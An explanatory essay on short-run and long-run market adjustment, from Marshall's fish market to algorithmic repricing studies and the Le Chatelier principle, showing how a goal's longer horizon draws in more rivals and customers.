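# Why a business goal judged over years depends on more actors than one judged over days: short-run and long-run market adjustment

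## Marshall's short and long run, and what a business goal depends on

In economics, the short run and the long run are periods defined by what people have time to change. In the short run, a firm can produce more or less with the premises and machines it already has. In the long run, it can also build new ones or scrap old ones, and other firms can enter or leave the trade. The English economist Alfred Marshall made the distinction standard through his textbook *Principles of Economics*, which was published in 1890 and reached its eighth edition in 1920. Economists use the distinction mainly to explain prices, but it is also relevant to how many other people a business target depends on. This matters to managers and, more recently, to anyone who gives such a target to an AI agent (an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction).

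If the owner of a grocer's shop tells the manager to bring in as much money as possible today, the takings depend on the prices the manager sets, the stock already on the shelves, and whoever comes in before closing time. If the owner instead asks for the most profit over five years, the manager also has to consider whether the supermarket down the road will match a price cut, whether customers will switch to ordering online, whether someone will open a second grocer's, and what shop assistants will cost in three years' time. Shopkeepers have long done some of this. Marshall described one in the working-class quarter of a manufacturing town who kept track of how many factories were running, for how many hours a week, and how wages had changed.

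The two cases have the same shop and manager and differ only in the horizon, the length of time over which the owner judges the goal.

### A fish market at three speeds

Marshall's best-known illustration follows one trade through a day, a year or two, and a generation.

On a single day, the supply of fish is whatever the weather allowed the boats to catch. Neither the fishermen nor the boatbuilders can change that quantity before evening, so only the buyers and sellers in the market can respond. Because the fish will not keep, the price settles where buyers will take what is there. The cost of catching the fish has, in Marshall's words, "no perceptible influence on the day's bargaining". Prices can therefore swing widely, and fish could be very expensive one day and be sold for manure two or three days later.

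Marshall gave a numerical example of this kind of bargaining, set in a country corn market where the farmers have already harvested the grain. A quarter is a measure of grain, and "s." stands for shillings.

| Price per quarter | Quarters that holders will sell | Quarters that buyers will take |
|---|---|---|
| 37s. | 1,000 | 600 |
| 36s. | 700 | 700 |
| 35s. | 600 | 900 |

At 37s. sellers would have 400 quarters left over, and at 35s. buyers would be 300 quarters short. The amounts offered and wanted match only at 36s. The price can settle there without anyone knowing the whole table. If buyers misjudge the sellers and the first 500 quarters sell at 37s., the price still has to fall before the rest will sell, and the market probably closes near 36s. with 700 quarters sold. Because corn keeps, a farmer can take his home unsold, so unlike the fish seller he has a reason to think about next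 month.

The example relies on everyone in the market paying about the same price, which is not always true of real fish markets. Graddy (1995), in *Testing for Imperfect Competition at the Fulton Fish Market*, found that individual buyers at the New York market paid different prices for fish of identical quality. Asian buyers, for instance, paid 7% less for whiting than white buyers did. So even a one-day score can depend on which customers turn up as well as on how many.

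Next Marshall supposed that a cattle disease makes meat expensive and dangerous for several years, so more people want fish. The fishing trade now has time to react, within limits. Good wages persuade sailors to stay in their fishing villages for a year or two instead of signing on with a ship. Owners refit old boats, and even vessels not built for fishing, and send them out. The price has to rise above its old level to attract this extra labour and equipment quickly. Marshall left out changes in the number of people who grow up as seafarers, because that number hardly changes in so short a time.

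Finally, Marshall supposed that the distaste for meat was permanent. Given enough years, more young people train as fishermen, and boatbuilders and netmakers work on a larger scale and organise themselves better. The price of fish then depends on what it costs to equip and crew a good boat once the trade has settled at its new size. If the sea shows no sign of running out of fish, that cost may be a little lower than before, so the same rise in demand can raise the price for two years and lower it after twenty. If the stocks thin out, crews must sail to more distant and deeper waters, and Marshall allowed that costs could then rise.

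The economist Axel Leijonhufvud, in *Marshall on Market Adjustment*, rewrote the example as a set of adjustments running at different speeds. Within a day T, an auction moves the price p until demand D equals the catch q:

p(t+1) = p(t) + f[D(p(t)) − q]

Here f is positive when buyers want more than the catch and negative when they want less. Overnight, each boat owner j compares the price he got, p*, with what the last of his catch cost him to land, s, and adjusts:

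q_j(T+1) = q_j(T) + h_j[s_j(q_j(T)) − p*(T)]

The function h is negative when cost exceeds price, so the owner cuts back, and positive when price exceeds cost, so he sets more nets or takes on more men. When the catches stop changing, the trade has reached its short-period equilibrium. If boats on average still earn more than normal profits, the industry adds capacity, which is the slowest adjustment. Leijonhufvud did not write a similar equation for it. Expanding firms face unfamiliar conditions and savings from larger scale that none of them foresees accurately, so a simple rule of thumb is a poor description of how they adjust.

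He also pointed out, following the economist John Hicks, that dealers in Marshall's market haggled over prices, whereas makers of branded goods set their own prices and plan output around them. Marshall knew that markets for branded goods were growing but had no comparable account of how they adjust. A grocer also posts prices, so the ordering of responses by speed applies to a shop more safely than the model of haggling dealers does.

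Salmon farming is one example of how little producers can change their output in the short run. *Are prices or biology driving the short-term supply of farmed salmon?* (2011) used monthly data from Norway and found that price had only a limited effect on short-term supply. The weight of live fish in the pens and the time of year mattered most. Farmers cannot respond to a high price this month by selling salmon that have not yet grown.

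### Four periods and the lack of a border between them

Marshall distinguished four classes of problem according to what "supply" means in each. Economists now call the shortest the market period.

| Period | What supply consists of | Who has time to respond | Marshall's rough length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market period | Goods already on hand or in sight | Buyers, and holders of the stock | None given; a market day in his examples |
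| Short run | What existing plant and skill can produce | Existing producers and their workers | A few months or a year |
| Long run | What new plant can produce, if it pays to build it | Investors, new firms, workers who retrain | Several years |
| Secular period | Whatever the growth of knowledge, population and capital allows | Whole generations | One generation to the next |

Each period is defined by what can change within it, so the lengths in the last column are only a guide. Modern textbooks define the short run more strictly than Marshall did. In their version, firms can change output but not plant, and no firm can enter. Marshall's refitted boats would break that rule, since some of them come into fishing from other work within a year or two. The stricter definition makes exact reasoning easier but is further than Marshall's from how trades behave.

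Inputs also adjust at different speeds. Marshall noted that printers could buy more type and presses much faster than the trade could train more compositors, the skilled workers who set the type, so a printing firm might be in the long run for its machines while still in the short run for its staff. Marshall wrote in the preface to his first edition that "what is a short period for one problem, is a long period for another". A price that looks normal over an hour on a produce exchange is a passing fluctuation over a year, and the year's normal price is a passing fluctuation over a century.

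In Marshall's example, the wage a cloth manufacturer should expect to pay depends on more people's decisions the further ahead he plans. To estimate the wages of loom workers, he might use what the neighbourhood pays now. If labour is scarce locally and he is looking several years ahead, he allows for workers moving in from elsewhere in England and estimates a lower wage. Looking further ahead still, he might notice that weavers everywhere earn less than comparable workers and that parents have started choosing other trades for their children. In that case he expects fewer weavers and a higher wage.

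These examples illustrate Marshall's general claim that we should give more attention to demand in short periods and to cost of production in long ones. He thought both always affect value, and compared asking which one governs it to asking which blade of a pair of scissors cuts the paper. When the stock is already at market, supply is fixed and changes in price come from demand. When producers can supply any amount at nearly the same unit cost, a surge in demand raises the price only until output catches up, and the price then returns to a level set by cost.

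Marshall also observed that distant consequences can affect short-run decisions. Suppose the direct cost of a bale of cloth is £100 and its fair share of rent, management and normal profit is another £100. A manufacturer with idle machines gains from any order above £100. Marshall nonetheless thought the price was unlikely to fall below about £150 in ordinary conditions, because each producer fears "spoiling the market". His customers would expect the low price next time, and other producers would resent him for it. This fear makes sense only for someone who will still be trading next season, so a manager judged only on results up to tonight has no such reason to refuse £101.

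### Holding other things equal

Marshall could analyze the fish trade over three lengths of time only by setting aside most other causes each time. He described this as putting the disturbing causes in a pound, as one pens stray animals, and named the pound *caeteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal". When he studied the two years of scarce meat, he left out the weather because its ups and downs cancel quickly, and the number of children raised to go to sea because it changes too slowly to matter. Economists then bring the causes back into the analysis a few at a time.

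Partial equilibrium applies this kind of analysis to one market, with prices and incomes elsewhere held fixed. General equilibrium analysis, which goes back to Marshall's contemporary Léon Walras, covers all markets as they adjust to one another. Marshall regarded partial analysis as a route toward general analysis. In the preface to the eighth edition, he described starting from a single commodity, adding groups of related commodities, and arriving at the division of the whole national income, where demand and supply in one trade respond to movements "in far remote fields of industry".

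Elasticity is the percentage change in a quantity caused by a 1% change in a price. If a 1% cut in the price of tea raises sales by 2%, the elasticity of demand is 2 (modern writers add a minus sign because the quantity moves in the opposite direction to the price). Marshall pointed out that the elasticity of demand for beef depends on what happens to the price of mutton. If beef becomes dearer while mutton stays at its old price, many households switch and beef sales fall sharply. If all fresh meat becomes dearer together, people cut back only moderately. A butcher who raises his price is in the first situation until the other butchers raise theirs, and then he is in something closer to the second.

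Holding other things equal is fairly safe over a few months, but Marshall warned that holding broad forces constant over a generation is a forced assumption, because even indirect influences can have large effects if they accumulate. He also saw that the long run has no natural stopping point. A complete long run would give the cloth trade time to adjust, then the makers of looms, then the makers of the tools that make looms, and so on until the economist has to imagine an economy that has stopped changing.

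Distance works much like time. Marshall imagined market gardeners selling vegetables in a country town with little outside interference. Some of them live almost as near to a second town and will cart their produce there for a slightly better price. If the second town trades closely with London, then London prices affect prices in the first town, although nobody bargaining there may know why prices changed.

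### Profit, market share and the footprint of a goal

The shop's two goals can now take a more exact form. Let p be the price of what it sells, c the cost of supplying one unit, q the number of units sold and F the fixed costs, such as rent, that do not vary with sales. Profit over a horizon of T years is

Π(T) = Σ δ^t × [(p_t − c_t) × q_t − F_t], summed over t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

The symbol δ is the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a decision-maker gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. Today's takings are just p × q for one day. (If the stock is already paid for and will be worthless tomorrow, the price that maximises takings also maximises the day's profit.)

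With δ = 0.95, discounting gives the five years weights of 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81. The first year carries about 22% of the total weight and its first day about 0.06%. Nearly four-fifths of the score therefore comes from later years, when every term inside the brackets may have changed. Sales in year four depend on rivals' prices, on how many shops there are by then and on what customers have become used to. Unit cost depends on wholesale prices and wages. The shop chooses its own price and, within limits, its own premises, but other people decide most of the rest.

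Market share is a firm's own sales divided by total sales in the market, so an owner who scores the manager on share makes rivals' sales part of the goal from the first day. Suppose the shop sells 100 loaves and the other bakers in town sell 300, which gives the shop a 25% share. If the others sell 400 tomorrow because a coach party stops at their end of town, the shop's share drops to 20%, although it sells as many loaves and takes as much money as before. Under a one-day takings goal, rivals matter only if they draw customers away from the shop.

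Saying that a score "depends on" somebody is still too loose, since almost anyone might affect almost anything by some tiny amount. The footprint of a goal is the set of actors whose plausible choices, made before the scoring date, would change the score by more than a stated amount. Write S(a) for the score when actor j makes choice a, and a* for the choice one expects from j. Then j belongs to the footprint if, for some plausible choice a,

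|S(a) − S(a*)| > ε

where ε is the threshold. Anyone using the definition has to state three things besides the horizon. One is the threshold, as a sum of money or as a percentage of the score. Another is whether an actor is a person or a group: no single customer who spends £3 a week will pass a 1% threshold, while the shop's customers taken together decide everything. The last is whether everybody else stays put when j acts, as in partial equilibrium, or reacts in turn.

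A longer horizon can remove actors from the list as well as add them. Suppose the shop takes £1,000 a day over 300 trading days a year, and the threshold is 1% of takings. A caterer who might place a one-off £60 order for a wedding can move today's takings by 6%, and so is in today's footprint. Over five years the same order is 0.004% of £1.5 million, and the caterer drops out, much as the weather dropped out of Marshall's two-year problem. Someone who opens a competing grocer's after two years and draws away a fifth of the trade has no effect on today's takings, but costs the shop £180,000 over the five years, or 12% of the total. Whether the footprint grows on balance depends on how many slow responses there are and how large they become.

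The actors a firm's score depends on can differ from those the firm can influence and those it affects. A firm can influence an actor if changing its own behaviour would change the actor's choices. The shop's five-year profit may depend heavily on whether the factory at the edge of town stays open, but the shop can't influence that decision. Its profit also depends on the supermarket's prices, over which it has some influence, because a price cut may provoke another. A firm can also affect people who have no effect on its score. Lorries that deliver at five in the morning may wake the whole street, but if the neighbours shop elsewhere and never complain, their lost sleep costs the shop nothing. That is very likely to remain true over one day, but over five years the neighbours have time to petition the council for a ban on early deliveries. If a ban would cost the shop enough to pass the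 threshold, the neighbours belong to the footprint of the five-year goal.

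## How rivals and customers respond to a price change

Reactions to a price change are the fastest of the market responses that make a five-year goal different from a one-day goal. When a firm cuts its price, some customers switch to it. Rivals notice that they are losing sales and cut their own prices, and some of the customers switch back. This sequence can take months or less than an hour. Whether the cut makes or loses money depends on how much of the sequence happens before the owner measures the result.

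### A price cut that gains for a month and loses over a year

Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units a day at $5 each. Each unit costs $3 to supply, so the firm earns $2,000 a day. It then cuts the price to $4.50, and its rivals take 30 days to match the cut.

| | Price | Units sold a day | Margin per unit | Profit a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $5.00 | 1,000 | $2.00 | $2,000 |
| After the cut, while rivals hold | $4.50 | 1,400 | $1.50 | $2,100 |
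| After rivals match | $4.50 | 1,100 | $1.50 | $1,650 |

A 10% price cut removes a quarter of the margin, so the firm has to sell a third more units (1,333 a day) to earn what it did before. While rivals keep their prices unchanged, sales rise by 40%, which is enough. Once rivals match the cut, customers who came only for the lower price have no reason to stay, and sales are only 10% above their original level. The elasticity of demand is about 4 when the firm changes its price alone and about 1 when all firms change theirs together. Marshall's butcher faced the same difference when he raised his price before the other butchers raised theirs.

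For 30 days the firm earns an extra $100 a day, $3,000 in total. After that it earns $350 a day less than it did at $5, and these losses cancel out the $3,000 by about day 39. By the end of the year the cut has lost the firm about $114,000 (335 days at $350, less the $3,000). If the rivals had never responded, the cut would have gained it $36,500.

In this example, nothing the rivals do affects the firm's total profit by day 30, so a manager judged on that total can ignore them. For a manager with a one-year target, the rivals' decision determines whether the cut was a good idea. From day 31, their choice between keeping their prices and matching the cut changes the firm's profit by $450 a day. If the threshold for the footprint is 1% of the profit the firm would have made without the cut, the rivals enter the footprint on day 32, about a week before the cut breaks even. Over the full year,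 their choice changes the firm's profit by about $151,000, or 21% of what it would have made without the cut.

A market-share goal gives a similar result. Suppose the rivals together sold 3,000 units a day before the cut, and 300 of the firm's 400 extra sales come from them. An owner who checks on day 30 sees that the firm's share has risen from 25% to 34%. Soon afterwards the rivals match the cut, everyone sells 10% more than at the start, and the firm's share returns to 25%, while it earns less on every unit than it did before the cut.

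Customers don't all notice a lower price on the first day, which the arithmetic ignores. If sales instead climb by 40 units a day and reach 1,400 on day ten, the firm loses $1,700 in those ten days, and its net gain by day 30 is only $300. The firm can also raise its price again after rivals match the cut. That limits its loss if they follow it back to $5, but if they stay at $4.50, it will lose customers to them.

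More generally, let g be the daily gain while rivals hold, l the daily loss after they match, and R the number of days they take to match. The total gain G from the cut after T days is

G(T) = g × T, if T is no more than R

G(T) = g × R − l × (T − R), if T is more than R

Setting the second line to zero gives the break-even time:

T = R × (1 + g/l)

With a gain of $100 and a loss of $350, the price cut's total losses cancel its total gains after about 1.29 times the rivals' delay. If rivals respond in a tenth of the time, that point comes ten times sooner.

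### How quickly rivals notice and reprice

Rivals can be slow to respond to a price change even when nothing technical stops them. *An Empirical Study of Pricing Strategies in an Online Market* used a year of hourly prices from about 20 firms that sold a computer component online. The firms could change their prices at any time, and the site listed the cheapest seller first, which helped that seller's sales. But firms tended to leave their prices unchanged, and the study found evidence that inattentive managers were part of the reason.

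Retailers can use software to track rivals' prices instead. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) uses hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large American online retailers (Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens), collected from April 2018 to October 2019. The retailers are anonymous in the results. Two could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, in the early morning, and the other two did so once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

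This pattern let Brown and MacKay test whether the fast retailers were reacting to the slow ones. They compared weeks in which a weekly retailer changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have but didn't. In the 72 hours after a weekly retailer's change, the fastest retailer made about 0.8 extra price changes on the same product, on top of its usual 5.7. The second-fastest made about 0.3 extra, on top of its usual 0.9. The daily retailer showed no reaction.

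The fast retailers took about 48 to 72 hours to react, even though they could reprice within the hour. Brown and MacKay suggest that they needed the time to collect and process rivals' prices. How often a firm can change its prices therefore doesn't reliably predict how soon it will respond to a particular rival. The test counts the fast retailers' price changes but doesn't show that they matched the new price, and most of the fastest retailer's changes evidently had other causes.

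Suppose the firm in the example is one of the weekly retailers, and its fast rivals match its cut on the third day. It gains $300 over three days, then loses $1,400 over the four days before it can change its price again, for a net loss of $1,100 within a week. If a fast retailer makes the same cut on a Monday against only weekly retailers, none of them can respond until Sunday. Two firms in the same market, with the same goal and horizon, can therefore have different footprints because their rivals respond at different speeds.

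Even small sellers on the major platforms can adjust automatically to rivals' prices with software that outside companies commonly offer, according to Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms*. Brown and MacKay quote an advertisement in which one provider, Repricer.com, promises a reaction within 90 seconds.

The next table applies different delays to the original example, with customers switching at once and the firm keeping its price at $4.50.

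| Rivals match after | Cut breaks even after | Result over one week | Result over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | It never falls behind | +$700 | +$36,500 |
| 284 days | About 365 days | +$700 | About zero |
| 30 days | About 39 days | +$700 | −$114,250 |
| 3 days | About 4 days | −$1,100 | −$126,400 |
| 1 hour | About 77 minutes | About −$2,430 | About −$127,700 |

Shortening the delay from 30 days to an hour changes the year's result by only about 12%, because rivals match the cut for most of the year either way. But it turns the one-week result from a gain into a loss. Automated repricing therefore makes some short-run goals depend on rivals who would otherwise respond too late to affect them. It also reduces the conflict between the two horizons. When rivals are slow, a manager judged on one week cuts the price and a manager judged on one year does not. When rivals respond within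 an hour, both managers have reason to leave the price alone.

When some retailers can change prices faster than others, prices can stay high even if rivals have no agreement not to undercut each other. In Brown and MacKay's model, a slow retailer knows that a faster one will respond to its price, usually with a slightly lower one, so it has less to gain from a low price. Their data fit this. The retailer that changed prices daily charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and those that changed prices weekly charged about 30% more. By fitting the model to the market, they estimated that average prices were 5% higher than they would be if all five retailers set prices simultaneously. This estimate comes from a simulation and depends on how well the model describes the way these retailers compete.

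Pricing rules that respond to each other can also produce prices that make no commercial sense. Brown and MacKay describe two sellers of a book about flies on Amazon. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Neither formula included whether a customer would pay the price. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually reached nearly $24 million, which would take a little over 50 rounds from a starting price of $100.

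### Petrol stations in Germany

Rivals' fast responses to a price change are easier to study at petrol stations, which sell almost the same product and display their prices outside. Since 2013, German stations have also had to report each price change to a public authority, and apps pass the new prices on to drivers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these reports to study what happened when pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

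The researchers had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly in several ways at about the same time. Stations that adopt may also differ from those that don't, for example in how well they are run. To reduce this problem, they used adoption among other stations of the same brand to predict whether a station would adopt. This assumes that a brand's decision to support the software has little to do with conditions at any one station.

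Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report that about 20% of stations appeared to adopt the software and that their margins rose by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. Assad and colleagues found no increase in these small markets unless every station adopted, and none at stations without a local competitor. Stations without a competitor should also have gained if the software had mainly helped to predict demand, so the increase probably came from a change in how stations competed.

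An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), has details on the timing. The draft used a somewhat different method to identify adopters, and some of its estimates differ from the later ones (for example, it put the average increase in margins at about 9%). In markets with two stations, it estimated the change in margins at different times after both had adopted:

| Time since both stations adopted | Estimated change in margin, cents per litre |
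|---|---|
| First six months | +0.6 |
| Seven to twelve months | +1.2 |
| More than a year | +3.9 |

Margins averaged about 8.4 cents in markets where neither station adopted. Only the last estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the draft concluded that margins began to rise about a year after both stations adopted. But the estimates increase from one period to the next, so they also fit a gradual rise from the start. The last estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 7.4 cents. Only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets had two adopters, and the data ended in December 2018, roughly 18 months after the main wave of adoption.

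Individual stations reacted much faster than that. After both stations in a market had adopted, the probability that one responded to the other's price cut within five minutes rose by about 18 percentage points. The draft found no similar rise in quick responses to price increases. It also found that the station that was usually more expensive set the lower price on about three days in thirty in markets without adopters, but almost never where both stations had adopted.

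In the example, if a rival matches the price cut within five minutes, the firm makes about 35 cents of extra profit before the losses begin. A program that tries out prices and learns from the results could stop cutting after enough failed cuts. That would explain why rivals respond within minutes but margins take months to rise. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers didn't know which programs the stations used or whether those programs learned by experiment.

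The draft also reported that stations' average response time fell from 64 to 54 minutes after an abrupt change in that measure. This doesn't cleanly estimate the software's effect, because the researchers used faster responses as one of their signs of adoption. An average of 54 minutes is also much slower than the speeds that software companies advertise.

In 2015 Shell promised German drivers with its loyalty card that each of its stations would match, within 30 minutes, the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. According to Assad and colleagues, two earlier studies found that average petrol prices rose very quickly afterwards. Shell's competitors could conclude from the promise that a price cut would win them few of Shell's regular customers. They didn't have to learn this by losing money, which may be why prices rose sooner than they did after stations adopted the software.

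### When rivals do nothing

Petrol stations and online pharmacies can see a competitor's new price almost at once, and their customers can easily compare prices. This is less true of much of what supermarkets sell. *Competitive Reactions to Advertising and Promotion Attacks* (Steenkamp, Nijs and colleagues, 2005) examined how brands in more than 400 consumer product categories responded to each other's price promotions and advertising over four years. The most common response was to do nothing. Brands that did react usually answered a promotion with a promotion, or advertising with advertising. There were few long-run consequences.

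Some of those passive brands may have missed an opportunity, but Steenkamp and colleagues concluded that doing nothing was often sensible. When brands retaliated, they often used methods that had little effect on sales. The outcome of most campaigns depended mainly on how consumers responded, and much less on how alert competitors were. In a 2002 working paper, *Competitive Reactions and the Cross-Sales Effects of Advertising and Promotion*, Steenkamp and colleagues reported that competitors' sales were generally unaffected, especially in the long run, and again attributed this to how consumers responded.

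If a promotion takes little trade from competitors, some of its extra sales may come from the brand's own customers, who stock up while the price is low. Suppose the firm in the example sells at $4.50 for one week and then goes back to $5, and all of the 2,800 extra units go to regular customers who would have bought them later at full price. Profit is $700 higher during the promotion and $5,600 lower in the following weeks, a net loss of $4,900. The long score turns negative even though no rival responds. These customers were already in the one-week footprint, but a one-week score counts only what they buy during the promotion.

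These findings show that rivals don't always enter the footprint, even over a long horizon. A rival with plenty of time to respond still stays outside it if none of its plausible responses would move enough customers to pass the threshold. The retaliation that Steenkamp and colleagues found ineffective may often have moved too few customers to pass it.

A rival that usually does nothing can still belong to the footprint, though, because the definition covers every plausible choice, even unlikely ones. Suppose the original cut is permanent, and rivals will either match it on day 30 or never match it. Over a year, the firm gains $36,500 if they never match it and loses about $114,000 if they do. The cut loses money on average if the chance of a match is above about 24%, so it would lose slightly even if rivals held their prices three times out of four.

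A competitor also has less reason to respond to a promotion that ends in two weeks than to a lasting low price. The arrival of a large discount store is more like a lasting low price. After a Wal-Mart opened in an American city, incumbent retailers' sales fell sharply on average, but supermarkets could limit their losses by cutting their regular prices. Average city prices for goods such as shampoo, toothpaste and laundry detergent also fell. Across 165 cities between 1982 and 2002, they generally fell by 1.5% to 3% in the short run and by about four times as much in the long run.

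## Why responses grow as equipment, habits and contracts change

A shopper can switch to a cheaper grocer the same day, but a customer who owns a machine, has signed a lease or is used to doing things a certain way may need years to respond fully to a new price. A firm that raises its price can therefore keep losing sales long after the owner has judged the first year's results.

### A guesthouse and its dryer

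Suppose a guesthouse has to dry 100 loads of linen a week. Its tumble dryer uses 5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per load, and staff can hang some loads outside instead. Hanging the first load costs 10p of staff time, and each further load costs 10p more than the last because the convenient space soon runs out. When electricity costs 20p per kWh, a load in the dryer costs £1, so staff hang ten loads and put the other 90 in the dryer.

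The price of electricity then rises permanently to 30p. The dryer's lease has a year left, so at first the guesthouse can respond only by using the dryer less. When the lease ends, the guesthouse can rent a dryer that uses 4 kWh per load for an extra £22 a week.

| | Loads in the dryer | Electricity a week | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20p, old dryer | 90 | 450 kWh | £95.50 |
| 30p, old dryer | 85 | 425 kWh | £139.50 |
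| 30p, new dryer | 88 | 352 kWh | £135.40 |

The 50% price rise reduces electricity use by 5.6% in the first year and by 21.8% after that, so the price elasticity of demand goes from about −0.11 to about −0.44. At the same electricity price, staff run slightly more loads through the new dryer than through the old one, but each load uses less power.

Economists call this pattern the Le Chatelier principle, after a similar idea in chemistry. When more things are free to adjust, the response to a lasting price change is at least as large as when fewer are, but not always larger. If electricity had gone up only to 22p, the new dryer wouldn't have saved enough to cover its rent, and the guesthouse would have responded in the same way after one year as after ten. The savings start to cover the rent at just under 25p.

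### Samuelson's version and its proof

Samuelson (1960), in *An Extension of the Lechatelier Principle*, called the scientists' version of the principle vague and restated it as a theorem about anyone who is maximising something. One application was rationing. A household that can't buy more than its ration of butter has fewer ways to respond when margarine becomes more expensive, so its demand for margarine is less elastic.

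In symbols, let x_S(p) be the amount a buyer purchases at price p when some of its choices are stuck, and x_L(p) the amount when all of them are free. Let p₀ be a price to which the buyer has fully adjusted. Then, at p₀,

|dx_L/dp| ≥ |dx_S/dp|

A small change in price moves long-run demand at least as much as short-run demand. This version applies to compensated demand, where the buyer receives just enough extra income to stay as well off as before. The equivalent assumption in the guesthouse example is that the guesthouse always dries 100 loads.

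The proof compares c_S(p), the lowest cost of drying the linen with the old dryer at price p, with c_L(p), the lowest cost with whichever dryer is best at that price. c_L can never exceed c_S, because the guesthouse could always keep the old dryer. The two are equal at p₀, because the old dryer was the best choice there. The gap c_S − c_L therefore reaches its minimum, zero, at p₀, so its second derivative there can't be negative.

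The slope of each cost curve is the amount of electricity the guesthouse buys. (At 450 kWh a week, an extra penny per kWh adds about £4.50 to the bill.) The second derivative of cost is therefore the slope of demand, and it follows that

dx_S/dp − dx_L/dp ≥ 0

Neither slope is positive, since no one in this problem buys more electricity when its price rises. The long-run slope must therefore be at least as steep as the short-run one.

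### Large price changes

The proof covers only small changes around p₀, and the result can fail for large ones. For example, a commercial laundry might earn £110 a day before it pays for drying. Its old dryer uses 250 kWh a day. An efficient one would use 150 kWh but cost £30 a day more to rent. At 20p per kWh, the laundry makes £60 a day with the old dryer and would make £50 with the new one, so it keeps the old one.

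If the price jumps to 50p per kWh, the old dryer costs £125 a day to run and the laundry closes. Once its lease ends, it can rent the efficient dryer, reopen and make a profit of £5 a day. Its electricity use falls from 250 kWh a day to zero in the short run, then recovers to 150 kWh in the long run, so the long-run response is less than half the short-run one.

*The LeChatelier Principle* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1996) extends the principle to large price changes, to buyers who receive no compensation for them, and to many problems in which returns don't diminish smoothly. The extension also requires that the buyer's choices reinforce one another.

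When wages fall, a firm that uses labour and machines hires more workers. If the two are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful, the firm later buys more machines, which gives it a reason to hire still more. If they are substitutes, it later scraps some machines, which also leads it to hire more. In both cases, hiring rises at least as much in the long run as in the short run. This result depends on the relation staying the same, and in the laundry example it changes. The efficient dryer is a substitute for electricity while the laundry is open, but once the laundry has closed, buying any electricity is worthwhile only with that dryer.

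### Adjustment that costs money and takes time

Milgrom and Roberts assumed that in the short run some things can't change and everything else can change for free. Most real adjustments are somewhere in between, as when a tenant can end a lease early by paying a penalty. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2024), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, let the buyer choose x to maximise

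F(x, θ) − C(x − x₀)

Here x₀ is the old choice, θ is the outside condition that has changed (such as a price), F is the buyer's payoff and C is the cost of adjusting. They assume that:

- raising one choice never makes it less attractive to raise another;
- a higher θ makes higher choices more attractive;
- making any part of an adjustment smaller never makes the whole adjustment dearer.

If all three assumptions hold, the short-run choice lies between the old choice and the new long-run one, leaving aside ties between equally good options. This result hardly depends on how the cost of changing varies with the size of the change. A flat fee for replacing a machine and a cost that climbs steeply with larger changes both satisfy the third assumption. The flat fee tends to produce one sudden change, while the climbing cost tends to produce a gradual one.

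Without the third assumption, buyers can overshoot. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which the ideal increase is 2 but the smallest increase possible at first is 3. For instance, a supplier might at first sell only in packs of three. A buyer who wants two more would buy three rather than none, then cut back to two when possible.

The buyer can then plan over many periods, discounting later ones. As long as θ stays between its old and new levels, the buyer has a best plan that never goes beyond the new long-run choice. For the response to grow or hold steady over time, θ must shift once and stay there, and adjustment costs must not change over time. With several choices to make, the result also requires a stronger form of the first assumption, and the cost of adjusting each choice must not depend on the others.

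Dekel and colleagues also studied decision-makers who consider only the current period. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, they adjust in the same direction as someone who plans ahead, but no faster. For example, a guesthouse manager with a one-year target may decide against buying a dryer that takes two years to pay for itself. How soon an electricity company sees the full effect of its price rise therefore depends partly on how far ahead its customers plan.

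### When the first response is the largest

Stockpiling is a common exception. Suppose the guesthouse buys 10 kg of detergent a month at £2 a kilo, and the supplier announces that the price will rise to £3 next month and then return to £2. The guesthouse buys 20 kg now and none next month. Its purchases in the expensive month fall by 100%, whereas a permanent rise to £3 might have reduced them by 10%. The amount of detergent it uses hardly changes. The theorem doesn't cover its purchases, because buying detergent this month reduces the benefit of buying more next month.

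The price cut in the previous section is another exception, since the firm lost most of its extra sales once rivals matched it. The principle concerns one buyer's response to a given price, and here the rivals' prices moved too. *LeChatelier-Samuelson principle in games and pass-through of shocks* (Alexandrov and Bedre-Defolie, 2017) shows that the principle still holds when other players adjust if the game is supermodular, which roughly means that when one player chooses a higher action, higher actions become more attractive to the rest. Prices often work like this. If one firm raises its price because its costs rise, its rivals can profitably raise theirs, and the first firm can then go higher still. So in the long run, a firm's price may respond more to a cost increase, even though its sales respond less to a price cut.

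### Household electricity in Illinois

Measuring how a response grows is hard because prices rarely change once and then stay at the new level. Illinois came fairly close to that kind of change. Households there gained the right to choose their electricity supplier in 2002, but by 2009 only 234 had switched, compared with 71,000 commercial and industrial customers. The state then let local governments choose a supplier for all their residents if voters approved. Households switched automatically unless they opted out, which few did.

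The new suppliers were cheaper largely because ComEd, the utility that served northern Illinois, was still tied to a long-term contract to buy power at a high price after a boom in shale gas had lowered the cost. Residents kept getting their bills from ComEd, but with a lower supply price.

Deryugina, MacKay and Reif (2020), in *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand*, studied 289 communities that made the change. From 479 communities that had not, they matched each one to the five with the most similar electricity use in 2008 and 2009. Use in the two groups moved in parallel before the votes, which suggests that the matches were good.

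| Months since the vote | Price compared with matched communities | Use compared with matched communities | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | −9% | +1.4% | −0.09 |
| 7–12 | −22% | +5.1% | −0.16 |
| 13–18 | −14% | +4.4% | −0.23 |
| 19–24 | −12% | +4.0% | −0.27 |
| 25–30 | −11% | +4.4% | −0.28 |

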